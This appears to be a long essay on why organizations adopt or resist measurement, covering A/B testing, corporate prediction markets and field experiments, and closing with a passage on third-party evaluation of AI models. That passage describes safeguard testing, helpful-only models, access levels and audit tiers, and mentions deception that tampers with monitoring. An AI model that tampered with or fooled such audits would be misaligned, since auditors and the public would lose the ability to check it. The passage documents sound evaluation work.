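By 2018 testing was routine at the largest internet companies. Thirteen organizations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix, met that year to compare methods, and together they had tested more than 100,000 changes in the previous year. Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues (2026), though that figure is not strictly comparable with the 2009 total of 44, which left out the search team's tests. Testing at Microsoft has continued since its sponsors left, Ozzie in 2010 and Kohavi in 2019.

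A/B tests were easier to spread than control charts for several reasons. Once a company has the software, another test costs little. Rivals were also running tests, and the "Experiment or Die!" poster quoted Google's chief economist. A test evaluates a page rather than a person, as Campbell had advised. A product manager whose idea fails can try another the following week, and may find the failure less embarrassing once most of the company's ideas have failed too.

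AI programming tools have since made it much easier to build new versions of a page, but they have not brought more visitors to test them on. In 2025 Dakuo Wang and colleagues tried replacing visitors with AI agents. They had 1,000 agents play different kinds of shoppers on Amazon's site, and the agents behaved broadly like human customers. That may be good enough for catching a confusing page early, but not for detecting a 0.5 percent improvement, because a slight mismatch between agents and people could be larger than that.

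### Start-ups

Testing is less common outside the large internet companies. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) found that relatively few technology start-ups had adopted A/B testing software, despite the attention it received in the business press. Those that did gained more page views and released more product features. Younger start-ups that tested also failed faster, while older ones were more likely to grow large. Faster failure can be a benefit if founders learn early that nobody wants the product. The later journal version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, found that firms that adopted testing performed 30 to 100 percent better after a year of use.

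The researchers did not assign the software at random, but they followed the same firms over time, so lasting differences between firms, such as a better founder, cannot explain the whole result. A start-up may still install testing software in the month it raises money or hires a marketing expert, and either could make it grow. The number of firms that have the software also does not show how many act on the results.

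The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because gains of 30 to 100 percent are unlikely to come from adjusting web pages. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half, and together they raised bookings by 6 percent. A start-up with 10,000 visitors a month, of whom 5 percent buy, would need about six months to detect a single 10 percent improvement. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji argue that start-ups use testing as part of a broader habit of experimentation, which helps them find new products and drop bad ones. This is plausible, but then much of the benefit may come from the habit, and the same managers might have done well without the software.

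### What the measure leaves out

A well-run experiment can mislead a company if it measures the wrong thing. A bug once made Bing show people very poor search results. Queries per person rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per person by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. Judged by either metric, the bug was an improvement. Bing's engineers came to prefer sessions per user, a count of how often people return, since people who find what they want are more likely to come back.

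MSN had a similar problem when its marketing staff wanted to add three shopping offers to the home page, which they expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. The team first agreed on the value of a lost click, based on what other MSN sites would pay for a visitor. It then showed the offers to 5 percent of American users for 12 days. Clicks and page views fell by only 0.35 percent, but the lost clicks were worth more than the offers would have earned. MSN dropped the idea, which would have looked profitable if the team had counted only revenue from the offers.

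Some benefits are hard to put a dollar value on. In the comments on Linden (2007), *A/B testing at Amazon and Microsoft*, a reader named Jeremy asked how Amazon could test its new chart of how many customers had given a product each star rating. Suppose a shopper will spend $300 on a camera regardless. With the chart, the shopper can rule out bad cameras quickly, look at more cameras and buy a better one. Amazon's revenue does not change, but the share of product views that end in a purchase falls, so the chart looks harmful by that measure. Linden agreed that tests often miss long-term effects and things that are difficult to measure, and suggested adding user studies and focus groups. Pritchett's objection to crude evaluation applies here, but Jeremy was asking for a better measure, not a return to the senior executive's opinion.

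Managers who check results early can make a different kind of error. If a manager checks a test ten times as the data arrive and stops at the first significant result, a page that makes no difference will look significant about 19 percent of the time instead of 5. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and the rest have no effect. If it checks each test once, at the planned end, it will find about 80 of the good ideas and get about 22 false winners by chance. If it checks ten times, it will get nearly 90 false winners, and they will make up about half of all its winners. Wald's sequential method avoids this error by requiring stronger evidence to stop early.

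Nobody knows how common this mistake is. Analytics Toolkit's *Analysis of 115 A/B Tests* found that about 70 percent of the published tests it examined had too few users to reliably detect the effects they could expect, a possible sign that many had stopped early. Analytics Toolkit sells software to fix such problems, and companies choose which tests to publish, so the figure is only a rough guide.

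Managers can also adopt testing superficially. They can test only trivial changes, choose the measure after seeing the results, or launch a feature because the team has already built it, even though it made no difference in the test. Kohavi's team advised against launching such features because each one adds code to maintain. Some city governments have run sound trials of their letters to residents and then ignored the winning version. A count of tests, even 100,000 a year, includes tests misused in all these ways.

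### Facebook's emotion study

People seldom know when they are in an A/B test. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. It hid some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another. People who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. When Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors published the study in June 2014, many users were furious that the company had tried to change their moods without asking. The journal published an editorial expression of concern about consent, and that October Facebook announced stricter internal review of sensitive research.

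Facebook adjusted its news feed all the time, and few people protested each change. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health*, people object to a randomized comparison of two acceptable policies but not to imposing either policy on everyone, even when nobody knows which is better. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought this was a mistake and called it the "A/B illusion".

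In 2019 Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies of this reaction with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections, and can print the steps on the doctors' badges or put them on a poster. Most participants accepted either plan. Many more objected when the director assigned patients at random to the two plans to learn which one saved more lives. Relevant professionals objected as much as other people.

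The researchers tested several explanations, and none accounted for the whole effect. One was that people believe experts should already know what works. Another was that people think a policy needs consent if it applies to half of a group but not if it applies to all of it.

Other researchers doubt that the dislike is so general. Robert Mislavsky and colleagues reported in 2020 that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst version. If so, users were angry with Facebook for hiding cheerful posts, and would have been angry even if it had done so without an experiment. In 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but they found little aversion in six modified versions and concluded that the result did not generalize. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust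 empirical phenomenon*, replied that the modified versions changed too many details at once to show which change mattered, and that some of the measures still showed aversion. The reaction seems real in at least some situations, but it is unclear how often companies should expect it.

Facebook got into trouble by publishing, so companies can easily avoid the same anger by keeping their tests private. Social media users still do not give specific consent to A/B tests and have no formal protection as research subjects. The risk is usually small when a site compares two headlines. For sensitive or deceptive tests, the health researchers recommend either running the test on a separate website that asks for consent or explaining it to participants afterward.

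## Prediction markets inside companies, 1990 to 2022

A company can test a new web page on a million visitors, but it cannot run an experiment to find out whether a new product will be ready by March. The engineers building the product often have a fair idea but may not want to tell their boss. In a prediction market, they bet on the answer, and the odds serve as a forecast.

Dozens of large companies have tried internal prediction markets. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, found that most companies dropped their markets after a short time, even though academic studies usually found the forecasts accurate.

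### How bets contradict a schedule

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if something happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a project ships by March 31 and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at $0.30, the traders as a group put the chance of shipping on time at about 30 percent. A trader who thought the chance was 50 percent would expect to make $0.20 on each contract and would buy, pushing the price up.

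Now suppose the project's manager has promised March 31 and the on-time contract starts at $0.80. A tester who knows that the software still crashes thinks the chance of finishing on time is 30 percent. For $0.20 she can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the project is late. She expects it to pay $0.70 on average, so she buys it, without having to contradict the manager in a meeting. Colleagues who have seen the same crashes also buy it, until the price of the on-time contract falls to about $0.30. The New York Times reported in 2008 that companies generally let employees bet anonymously, with play money and modest prizes.

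If the market is accurate, three of every ten projects that trade at $0.30 will ship on time, so the manager may still be right about this one. But if the project is late, the manager can no longer say that nobody predicted the delay.

The economist Robin Hanson probably built the first company market in 1990, for 18 people at Project Xanadu, a software start-up. They bet on questions such as whether anyone would achieve cold fusion by 1991. A former participant recalled on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that the bettors were all software developers who knew little about events at the parent company. Their bets could therefore provide little information about that company, which then reorganized and shut Xanadu down.

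Later trials had more to do with business. Yagudin and colleagues cite a market at Siemens in the 1990s whose traders were sure a software project would be late, while the company's planning tools indicated it could meet the deadline. A market at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's own process did, but it seems to have ended when the academics who had helped run it left.

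### Google, Ford and Firm X

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) is the most thorough study. It compares Google's market with those at Ford and at a basic materials company it calls Firm X. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) named that company as Koch Industries and gave more detail on the design. Bo Cowgill had a stake in the result because he had helped create Google's market before he became an economist.

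| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005 to 2007 | 2010 | 2008 to 2013 |
| Who could bet | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| People who bet | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as user numbers and deadlines | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Rewards | $10,000 in prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
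| Cut in squared error compared with experts | About a quarter | About a quarter | Under a tenth |

Mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, so cutting it by 25 percent reduces the typical miss by only about 13 percent. If an expert's forecasts of weekly sales typically miss by 1,000 cars, a market with a 25 percent lower mean squared error will typically miss by about 870.

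The Ford comparison used only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google the evidence was statistically stronger, but the expert was easier to beat. A product manager would split the possible numbers of Gmail users into five ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers derived a forecast from them. The manager may have put less effort into setting these ranges than Ford's professional forecasters put into their forecasts.

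Google's traders were also too optimistic, especially about deadlines. According to the draft's estimates, a contract on a project finishing on time that cost $0.50 paid out only about $0.25 on average. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on good news about it. Other well-informed employees bet against them, and the bias had faded by the end of the period. If anything, then, the prices made managers' doubtful deadlines look more achievable than they were.

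Google and Ford both gave examples of decisions that their markets had affected. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily that it would fail again. Another executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", said that management had looked into the problem, and promised to fix it. Google filled the job that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its market.

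### Google tries twice

Google's first market, Prophit, opened in April 2005 and covered more than 60 percent of the company's quarterly goals. Dan Schwarz writes in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that about 20 percent of employees placed bets over the next three years. The company displayed the prices on its internal home page.

Prophit's founders saw the internal market as a trial for a public product. American gambling law was an obstacle, so Google joined Microsoft and Yahoo in asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator, to allow such markets. Cowgill went to Washington to make the case in March 2010. But Congress was tightening financial rules after the financial crisis, and the effort stalled. Google's managers stopped assigning engineers to the project, its founders gradually moved on, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. Cowgill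 later regretted that they had not treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

Schwarz, a Google engineer, wanted to try again with a market designed to influence decisions. He first built one at Waymo, the self-driving car company that had grown out of Google, where divisions measured safety in different ways and did not all have access to the same data. He asked engineers to forecast the safety measures and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice president told him that the forecasts would help divisions communicate, but then said that his division's goal was to restrict such information. Waymo had recently accused a former engineer of taking its secrets to Uber, so the vice president had reason to be cautious.

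Back at Google, Schwarz launched Gleangen in April 2020, when employees were working from home and wanted to know when offices would reopen. In several cases the market gave high odds to a pandemic policy long before the company adopted it. Google announced in December 2021 that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. By late 2022 about 15,000 people had placed a bet, ten times as many as on Prophit, but the company had grown so much that they made up only 8 percent of employees.

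Schwarz found it much harder to interest managers. He ran pilots for one division after another, and most managers were friendly, but few would commit staff or money. His best prospect was the team that forecast the computers, power and land Google's data centers would need. Forecasting too much could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and forecasting too little could leave Google's products short of computing power. Most of the team's managers accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate. But the company rewarded them for making the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, and they stood to gain little from better accuracy. The forecasts also helped to settle which parts of Google got scarce computers, and a market would have disturbed those arrangements.

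In 2022 Schwarz ran a forecasting contest on large language models. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's executives scrambled to respond. The contest had asked when Google would add such models to Gmail, but the executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would add them to Outlook. Schwarz concluded that a company can forecast its competitors with far less friction than it can forecast itself.

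Gleangen became an official project, and a Google team was still running it in August 2024, almost two years after Schwarz left. Unlike Prophit, it outlasted its sponsor, but Schwarz gives no example of a business decision that it changed.

### Excuses, costs or salesmanship

Hanson argues that companies resist prediction markets because the markets take away managers' excuses. In *Heads In The Sand* (Overcoming Bias), he says that managers of failed projects like to claim no one could have foreseen the failure, which is hard to maintain when there is a record of colleagues betting on it. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he reports that the firms he tried to sell markets to usually believed they were cheap and accurate, but still did not want them.

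He does not think the managers are being foolish. A leader needs allies to keep a large project going, and a bad forecast can scare them off. Teams also tend to work hardest when meeting a deadline looks possible but uncertain, so a price of $0.05 might make them give up. The manager of ten projects, whose budget shrank when tests exposed the failures, would have similar reasons to keep a market out.

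The best evidence for Hanson's explanation comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who knew of four companies where senior managers had shut down or limited a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which they could not name, became a famous debacle. They also suggest that the managers may have had more innocent motives. The managers may already have known about the problem and not wanted to discourage everyone else, or they may have feared creating inside information, which employees could not legally use to trade the company's shares. Google kept its advertising revenue out of Prophit to avoid creating inside information.

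Two other patterns fit Hanson's account. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, notes that front-line staff and top managers were keener on the markets than middle managers, whose influence depends partly on knowing things that others do not. Firm X kept its market going for nearly five years, and its traders bet almost entirely on outside events, such as the price of spandex in China, for which nobody at the firm had promised a particular result.

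Google's experience fits less well. Its executives laughed at the bad odds and acted on them, and Prophit ended because its public launch failed. The supply-chain managers weren't protecting an excuse either, since Google rewarded them partly for accountability. A new system would have disrupted their work, and the savings would have gone to Google.

Yagudin and colleagues put more weight on ordinary costs, though they were more confident that the markets fail to catch on than about why. If 20 employees whose time costs $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the answer costs between $1,000 and $40,000. A useful question must concern something that employees know, that managers are unsure about, and that someone can settle clearly afterward. Few questions meet all three conditions. Even a real improvement in accuracy may be too small to notice, such as when forecasts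 are typically off by 870 cars instead of 1,000.

They also point out that companies buy software that forecasts sales, staff departures and project schedules. This counts against Hanson's explanation, because a manager who wanted to keep his excuses would not buy a program that predicts late projects. The evidence is not decisive, since the manager may be the only person who sees the program's forecast, whereas everyone can see a market price.

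Cost cannot explain the data center case, because a slightly better forecast could have saved enough money to pay for thousands of questions. Clumsy software, another explanation in the report, is also less convincing now that people trade tens of billions of dollars a month on the public markets Kalshi and Polymarket (Parisi 2026, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*).

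Cowgill blames his own team's strategy of attracting as many bettors as possible, as Google did with its public products, instead of selling the market to decision-makers with the consulting that business software usually requires. Schwarz knew of the advice to sell to decision-makers and later admitted that he had followed it poorly, so neither of Google's markets was a fair test of it. Hanson did try to sell directly to firms and failed, but his failure alone is weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

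The three explanations differ in how many measures they apply to. High costs and awkward questions are mostly problems of prediction markets, and do not explain why molders would strike over a stopwatch. Poor salesmanship could hurt any tool, but better salesmanship could fix that. Only Hanson's explanation, that managers want to keep their excuses, predicts trouble for every measure that exposes failure. He wrote in 2011 that firms were usually just as uninterested in randomized experiments. Yet internet companies now run enormous numbers of them, and audits and control charts also spread although they exposed people's failures. The wish to keep excuses can therefore explain why managers resist a measure, but not, by itself, why prediction markets failed where other measures succeeded.

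Hanson's answer is that it depends on what other firms do. In *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a world where nobody keeps cost accounts, so anyone who proposed them would seem to be accusing a colleague of theft. If every firm kept them, a manager who wanted to stop would be suspected of theft instead. He hopes prediction markets may one day become just as awkward to refuse.

But Dow Chemical adopted cost accounting before it was normal, because its investors wanted to know what bleach cost and had the power to insist. No large customer has required a supplier to run a prediction market, and no regulator has made one compulsory. American gambling and insider-trading rules have made the markets harder to run. No company has beaten its rivals so visibly with a market that they felt they had to copy it. Supporters could therefore only demonstrate the markets, and at Google this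 won over thousands of bettors but few of the managers who would have had to use the forecasts.

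## Studies of why organizations adopt or ignore useful practices, 1983 to 2024

One company's history is not enough to determine whether excuses, costs or poor salesmanship kept Google's managers away from prediction markets. Researchers can separate causes better when many organizations face the same choice, and better still when they can randomly choose which ones get help. The best studies of this kind cover city governments, hospitals and factories. Some of the practices studied were not measurements, but all of them depended on people who might lose from them or had other work to do.

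### Civil service examinations

In the 1880s, American mayors commonly gave city jobs to people who had worked for their party. Reformers wanted cities to hire by written examination instead. This threatened the insiders, in this case politicians, by taking away one of the most useful favors they could offer.

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tracked the adoption of civil service reform in 167 cities from 1880 to 1935. The reform spread quickly in the few states, including New York and Massachusetts, that required their cities to adopt it. In other states, where each city could decide for itself, it spread gradually over decades.

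Tolbert and Zucker then examined which cities had adopted the reform voluntarily. They used characteristics such as a city's size and its share of immigrants as signs of how much it needed the reform, and found that these predicted which cities adopted early but not which adopted late. They concluded that the early cities were solving a problem of their own, while the late ones were doing what people had come to expect of a properly run city.

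The study reached its conclusion about late adopters by elimination, so a city may have had a good reason in 1925 that the figures did not capture, such as a scandal over unqualified policemen. The study also counted formal adoption, but a mayor could set up an examination board and still fill posts with "temporary" staff who never sat an examination. The evidence that state laws had an effect is more convincing, although the states that passed them probably already had stronger reform movements.

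The federal audit requirement of 1934 led few more companies to hire auditors, because managers who needed investors had already done so. Mayors had much less reason to give up patronage voluntarily. A legal requirement probably increases adoption most when the people who would otherwise decide whether to adopt a practice would lose from it.

### Early and late hospitals

Hospitals went through similar stages when they took up total quality management. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used a survey and existing records on more than 2,700 American hospitals to measure how closely each hospital's quality practices matched the pattern set by other adopters. Early adopters changed the practices to suit their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard version and gained legitimacy with outsiders.

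Contact with other hospitals had opposite effects on early and late adopters. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Customization or conformity?*, the researchers expected early adopters with many allied hospitals in the program to depart further from the standard version, and late adopters with many such allies to follow it more closely. The data strongly supported their theory. An early hospital could perhaps ask its allies what had worked and choose accordingly, whereas a late one saw the same program everywhere and may have felt expected to adopt it too.

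The hospitals chose when to adopt, so the early ones may have been better run. But poor management would not explain why the late hospitals that copied most closely won more approval. Copying also differs from surface adoption, since a hospital could install the standard program and use it every day. On average, though, closer copying went with lower efficiency, according to AcaWiki. Staw and Epstein found that quality programs brought large companies admiration without better profits, possibly because their sample included many late adopters.

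### Free consultants for Indian mills

Unlike the researchers above, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, could choose who adopted, because they were providing the practices for free. They worked with 17 Indian cotton-weaving firms with 28 plants in total. At 20 of the plants, consultants from an international firm spent about a month diagnosing problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 practices, such as recording defects and analyzing them daily, tracking yarn stocks, and giving each manager defined duties. At 14 of these plants, which the researchers had chosen at random, the consultants stayed for another four months to help make the changes. The other six got only the diagnosis.

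The plants that got help went from using about a quarter of the 38 practices to using nearly two thirds. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs business experiments, reports that their defects fell by about a third and their inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4 percent. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. The changes added about $325,000 to a plant's annual profit. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, which the added profit would have covered in about nine months.

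The estimated gain of 17 percent is uncertain because the study covered so few plants. A 2011 draft by Bloom and colleagues had put the gain at 11 percent. The firms had also agreed to give the project their time, so they may have been more willing to change than neighboring firms.

The researchers thought the owners had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Owners had not heard of some practices and doubted that others would be profitable. Some saw no need to track defects because their cloth was as good as that of other local mills. Competitors did not force them to improve, because a well-run firm could not easily expand and take their customers. Owners usually trusted only family members to run a plant, so the number of brothers and sons limited how much a firm could grow.

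The results at the control plants suggest that owners were not merely unaware of the practices. After a month of expert diagnosis and recommendations, these plants increased the share of practices they used by only 12 percentage points, compared with 38 at the plants that also got help implementing them. They typically skipped the harder ones, such as daily quality meetings and formal monitoring. Perhaps the owners did not know how to carry out these practices. Or perhaps plant managers were reluctant because a daily record of defects would expose their mistakes, and it took a consultant on site to keep them at it. The results are consistent with both explanations.

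Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used many more than the control plants. The firms most often blamed the departure of managers and the directors' lack of time. The evidence on whether a practice outlasts its sponsor is therefore mixed, since about half of the practices continued after the consultants left, but many were dropped when the managers who had learned them left.

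By the time of the follow-up, many of the practices had spread from the plants in the experiment to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. An owner with figures from one of his own plants had seen the practice work and could order his other plants to copy it, advantages that a rival lacked. Demonstration at Microsoft had also worked mainly inside the company.

Workers did not necessarily share in the gains. Innovation Growth Lab reports that by the follow-up, the firms that got help had cut their workforce by about a quarter, and the number of looms per worker had risen by 27 percent.

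### The cutters of Sialkot

The Pakistani city of Sialkot makes a large share of the world's soccer balls. Workers use a metal die to stamp hexagons and pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather, and some of the sheet is wasted because pentagons don't fit together without gaps. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a die the researchers invented to pack the pentagons more tightly. They gave it to 35 firms chosen at random from 132. The die could save money for nearly every firm, but 15 months later only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

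The reason was that most of the firms paid cutters for each ball, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least at first. Suppose a cutter earns 2 cents a ball and cuts 300 balls a day, for $6. With the new die each ball takes 10 percent longer, so he cuts 273 and earns $5.46. The owner saves 4 cents of leather on every ball, or nearly $11 a day. If the owner raised the rate to 2.2 cents, the cutter would earn $6 again and the owner would still gain more than $10 a day.

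However, the owner would have to know that the die saved money, and would ask the cutter, who had a reason to say it did not work. The reason owners most often gave for not adopting the die was that their cutters were unwilling to use it.

The researchers tested this explanation with a second experiment on the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. At about half of these firms, the researchers offered one cutter and one printer roughly a month's wages if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Of the 13 firms that got the offer and had not yet adopted the die, five now adopted it. None of the non-adopters without the offer did. The payment was tiny compared with what a firm stood to save.

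Atkin and colleagues took the result as support for the view that workers' incentives had blocked the die. They also looked for other explanations, but according to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, neither the skill of managers and workers, the size of the firm, nor the quality of its balls explained who adopted it. Still, five firms is a small number, and the payment both gave the worker a reason to cooperate and put a working demonstration in front of the owner. A payment with no demonstration, or a demonstration by an outsider, would have shown which mattered. The workers' change of attitude probably mattered more, because the researchers had already explained the die to the owners, with little effect, when they gave it to them.

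Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, concluded in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that owners who want truthful reports from workers about a new technology may have to give them a share of its benefits. Taylor had faced a similar problem with machinists who hid how fast they could work.

### Seventy-three city trials

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) studied a case where, unlike in Sialkot, hardly anyone stood to lose from the new practice. Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team helped 30 American cities run 73 randomized trials of letters, emails and other messages. A typical trial tested whether more people paid an overdue traffic fine if the city sent them a simpler letter. On average the new versions raised the response rate from about 15 to 17 percent. The cities had helped design the new messages,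 and their lawyers and communications staff had already approved them.

The researchers had records of every trial the team completed with these cities, including the failures. Starting in March 2021, they spent a year contacting all 67 city departments involved, an average of four times each, to ask what each one now sent and get a copy. They defined adoption leniently, counting any city that had used one of the new versions at any time after the trial, even if it had since stopped.

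Twenty of the 73 trials passed, or 27 percent. Whether a version had worked made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the versions that had brought a statistically significant improvement, and 25 percent of the rest. By far the best predictor was whether the city had been sending some form of the message before the trial. Cities that already sent one adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials, whereas only 6 of 52 messages that began with the trial survived it. The published percentages imply these counts:

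| Adopted by the city | Trial found a significant improvement | Trial did not |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent a message of this kind | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Message began with the trial | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

The top row suggests that evidence mattered where the city had a routine that the evidence could change, although with so few trials a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. In the bottom row, evidence made no visible difference, and the cities kept one of the 23 new messages that clearly worked.

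DellaVigna and colleagues explain this as organizational inertia. A city can reword a letter it already sends every March in an afternoon, but to send a new letter every March, someone has to compile the addresses, find money for stamps and remember to do it. In the trials of new messages, cities that did not adopt the message sent nothing, rather than a differently worded version.

The gap was just as large for emails, so postage does not explain it. It also appeared between trials within the same city, so it was not simply that cities with existing letters were better run. Adoption was higher when a staff member from the trial still worked in the department (33 against 19 percent), which is consistent with what the Indian firms said about departing managers, but that difference could be chance. Because nobody assigned the existing letters at random, some unrecorded difference between the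 two kinds of trial may account for part of the gap, though it would have to be large.

Before publishing, the team asked 118 researchers, government workers and others to predict the results. Their guess for the overall rate, 32 percent, was close, but even those who run such trials for a living underestimated the importance of routine. The forecasters expected existing messages to have an advantage of 11 percentage points, and the actual advantage was 55.

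Adopting every version that improved results would have raised responses in the cities' trials by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The versions the cities did adopt raised them by 0.9 points.

The researchers then surveyed officials, including some from cities that had ignored a successful trial, about what would help. The officials rated priority from decision-makers above money, training or staff, and rated stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One said evaluation was an "extra" on top of regular work and dropped off the list unless a manager expected it. Officials may prefer to blame their superiors, but their answers fit the study's other findings.

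Cities that volunteer for randomized trials are probably more interested in evidence than most, so the 27 percent adoption rate may be too high for city governments in general. Rates in other settings vary widely. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a car rental company that tested lower prices for older cars at ten sites and adopted them at none. They also cite 41 projects backed by the American aid agency USAID, of which 24 percent reached more than a million people. The aid projects that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely as those that had to build one, though they may also have been cheaper.

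Nobody has comparable records for A/B tests inside companies. The forecasters expected firms to do better than cities, which is plausible, since changing a web page is already routine and takes engineers only minutes. The researchers suspect that firms have the same trouble wherever a person must decide to launch the winning version, and that only software that launches it automatically would avoid the problem.

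### Ignorance, interest or routine

The experiments disagree about the main barrier to adoption. Bloom and colleagues blamed ignorance, and Atkin and colleagues blamed the interests of employees. Neither explanation fits the cities well. When the researchers contacted city staff years later, 14 of the 15 who mentioned the trial results remembered them correctly. Employees also had little reason to resist a change such as a clearer letter about parking fines, which didn't threaten anyone's job.

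People may not know the value of a practice because someone benefits from their ignorance. The owners in Sialkot did not know what the die was worth, partly because the people they relied on for information would lose money by telling them. An owner who tells a researcher that he never knew about a practice may have been kept ignorant in the same way, and the Indian study could not easily detect this because it relied partly on what owners said. Pritchett's advocates similarly kept both their funders and themselves ignorant.

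Information alone is sometimes enough to get a practice adopted. *How Research Affects Policy* includes an experiment in which some Brazilian mayors were randomly invited to a session on research into tax reminder letters. Their cities were more likely to send such letters a year or two later. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the data and estimated that the session was much more persuasive for cities that were already sending reminders, although another model fitted the data about as well. The mayors had little reason to resist the letters, which bring in taxes and don't expose anyone.

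The studies agree more about what overcomes these barriers. In all three experimental settings, the practice did better when the people who had to carry it out (cutters, plant managers or the clerk who sends the letters) had a reason to use it or already had a place for it in their work. Good evidence helped only once one of these conditions was met. The same can be said of the control charts that American companies filed away after the war.

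A mandate can give an organization both a reason to adopt a practice and a place for it in its routine. When New York required its cities to hold civil service examinations, someone in each city had to run them every year, whether or not the mayor approved. The officials who asked their superiors for priority wanted a milder version of this. But only Tolbert and Zucker compared organizations under a mandate with others, and they did not measure whether the examinations led cities to hire better people. The hospital study is a reason for caution, because organizations that adopt practices to satisfy outsiders tend to adopt the standard form rather than the useful one.

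The Sialkot study suggests paying the people who stand to lose instead. The FAA did something similar in 1976 when it offered pilots immunity for their reports. A small payment was enough in Sialkot because the cutters would lose only a little income, probably only for a while. A surgeon with a high death rate, or a manager whose project would be closed because of the tests, has far more to lose than a month's wages.

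## Third-party evaluations of AI models, 2023 to December 2026

Developers of advanced AI models, like surgeons, have far more to lose from measurement than the cutters in Sialkot did. Outside evaluators may learn valuable secrets, delay a launch or publish a developer's mistakes. Yet some developers have let outsiders test their models since 2023, and in December 2026 six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

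### What an outside evaluator does

A large AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Nobody can tell what a model can do from its weights alone, so people have to test it.

In a capability test, evaluators try to find out how much harm people could do by misusing a model. They might give it a program with a security flaw and see whether it can write code that exploits the flaw. The public version may refuse even if it is able to do this, so evaluators prefer a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Even that version may fail at a task it could do with better instructions, so it is easier to prove that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

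Evaluators test safeguards by trying to get the public version of a model to give dangerous help. If they make 300 attempts and all fail, they still cannot confidently rule out a success rate of 1 percent, because at that rate 300 attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts with the same success rate would expect about ten successes.

Evaluators can also review how the developer works, such as whether it follows its own rules for releasing a model and how it protects the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, so an evaluator who tested only the public service might approve a company whose weights were easy to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026), the most detailed proposal for AI audits, therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company.

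What evaluators can find depends on their access. With black-box access, they send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access includes the model's weights. To review the company, evaluators also need internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues combined these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

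| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some without safeguards, and selected documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside the main systems, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
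| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

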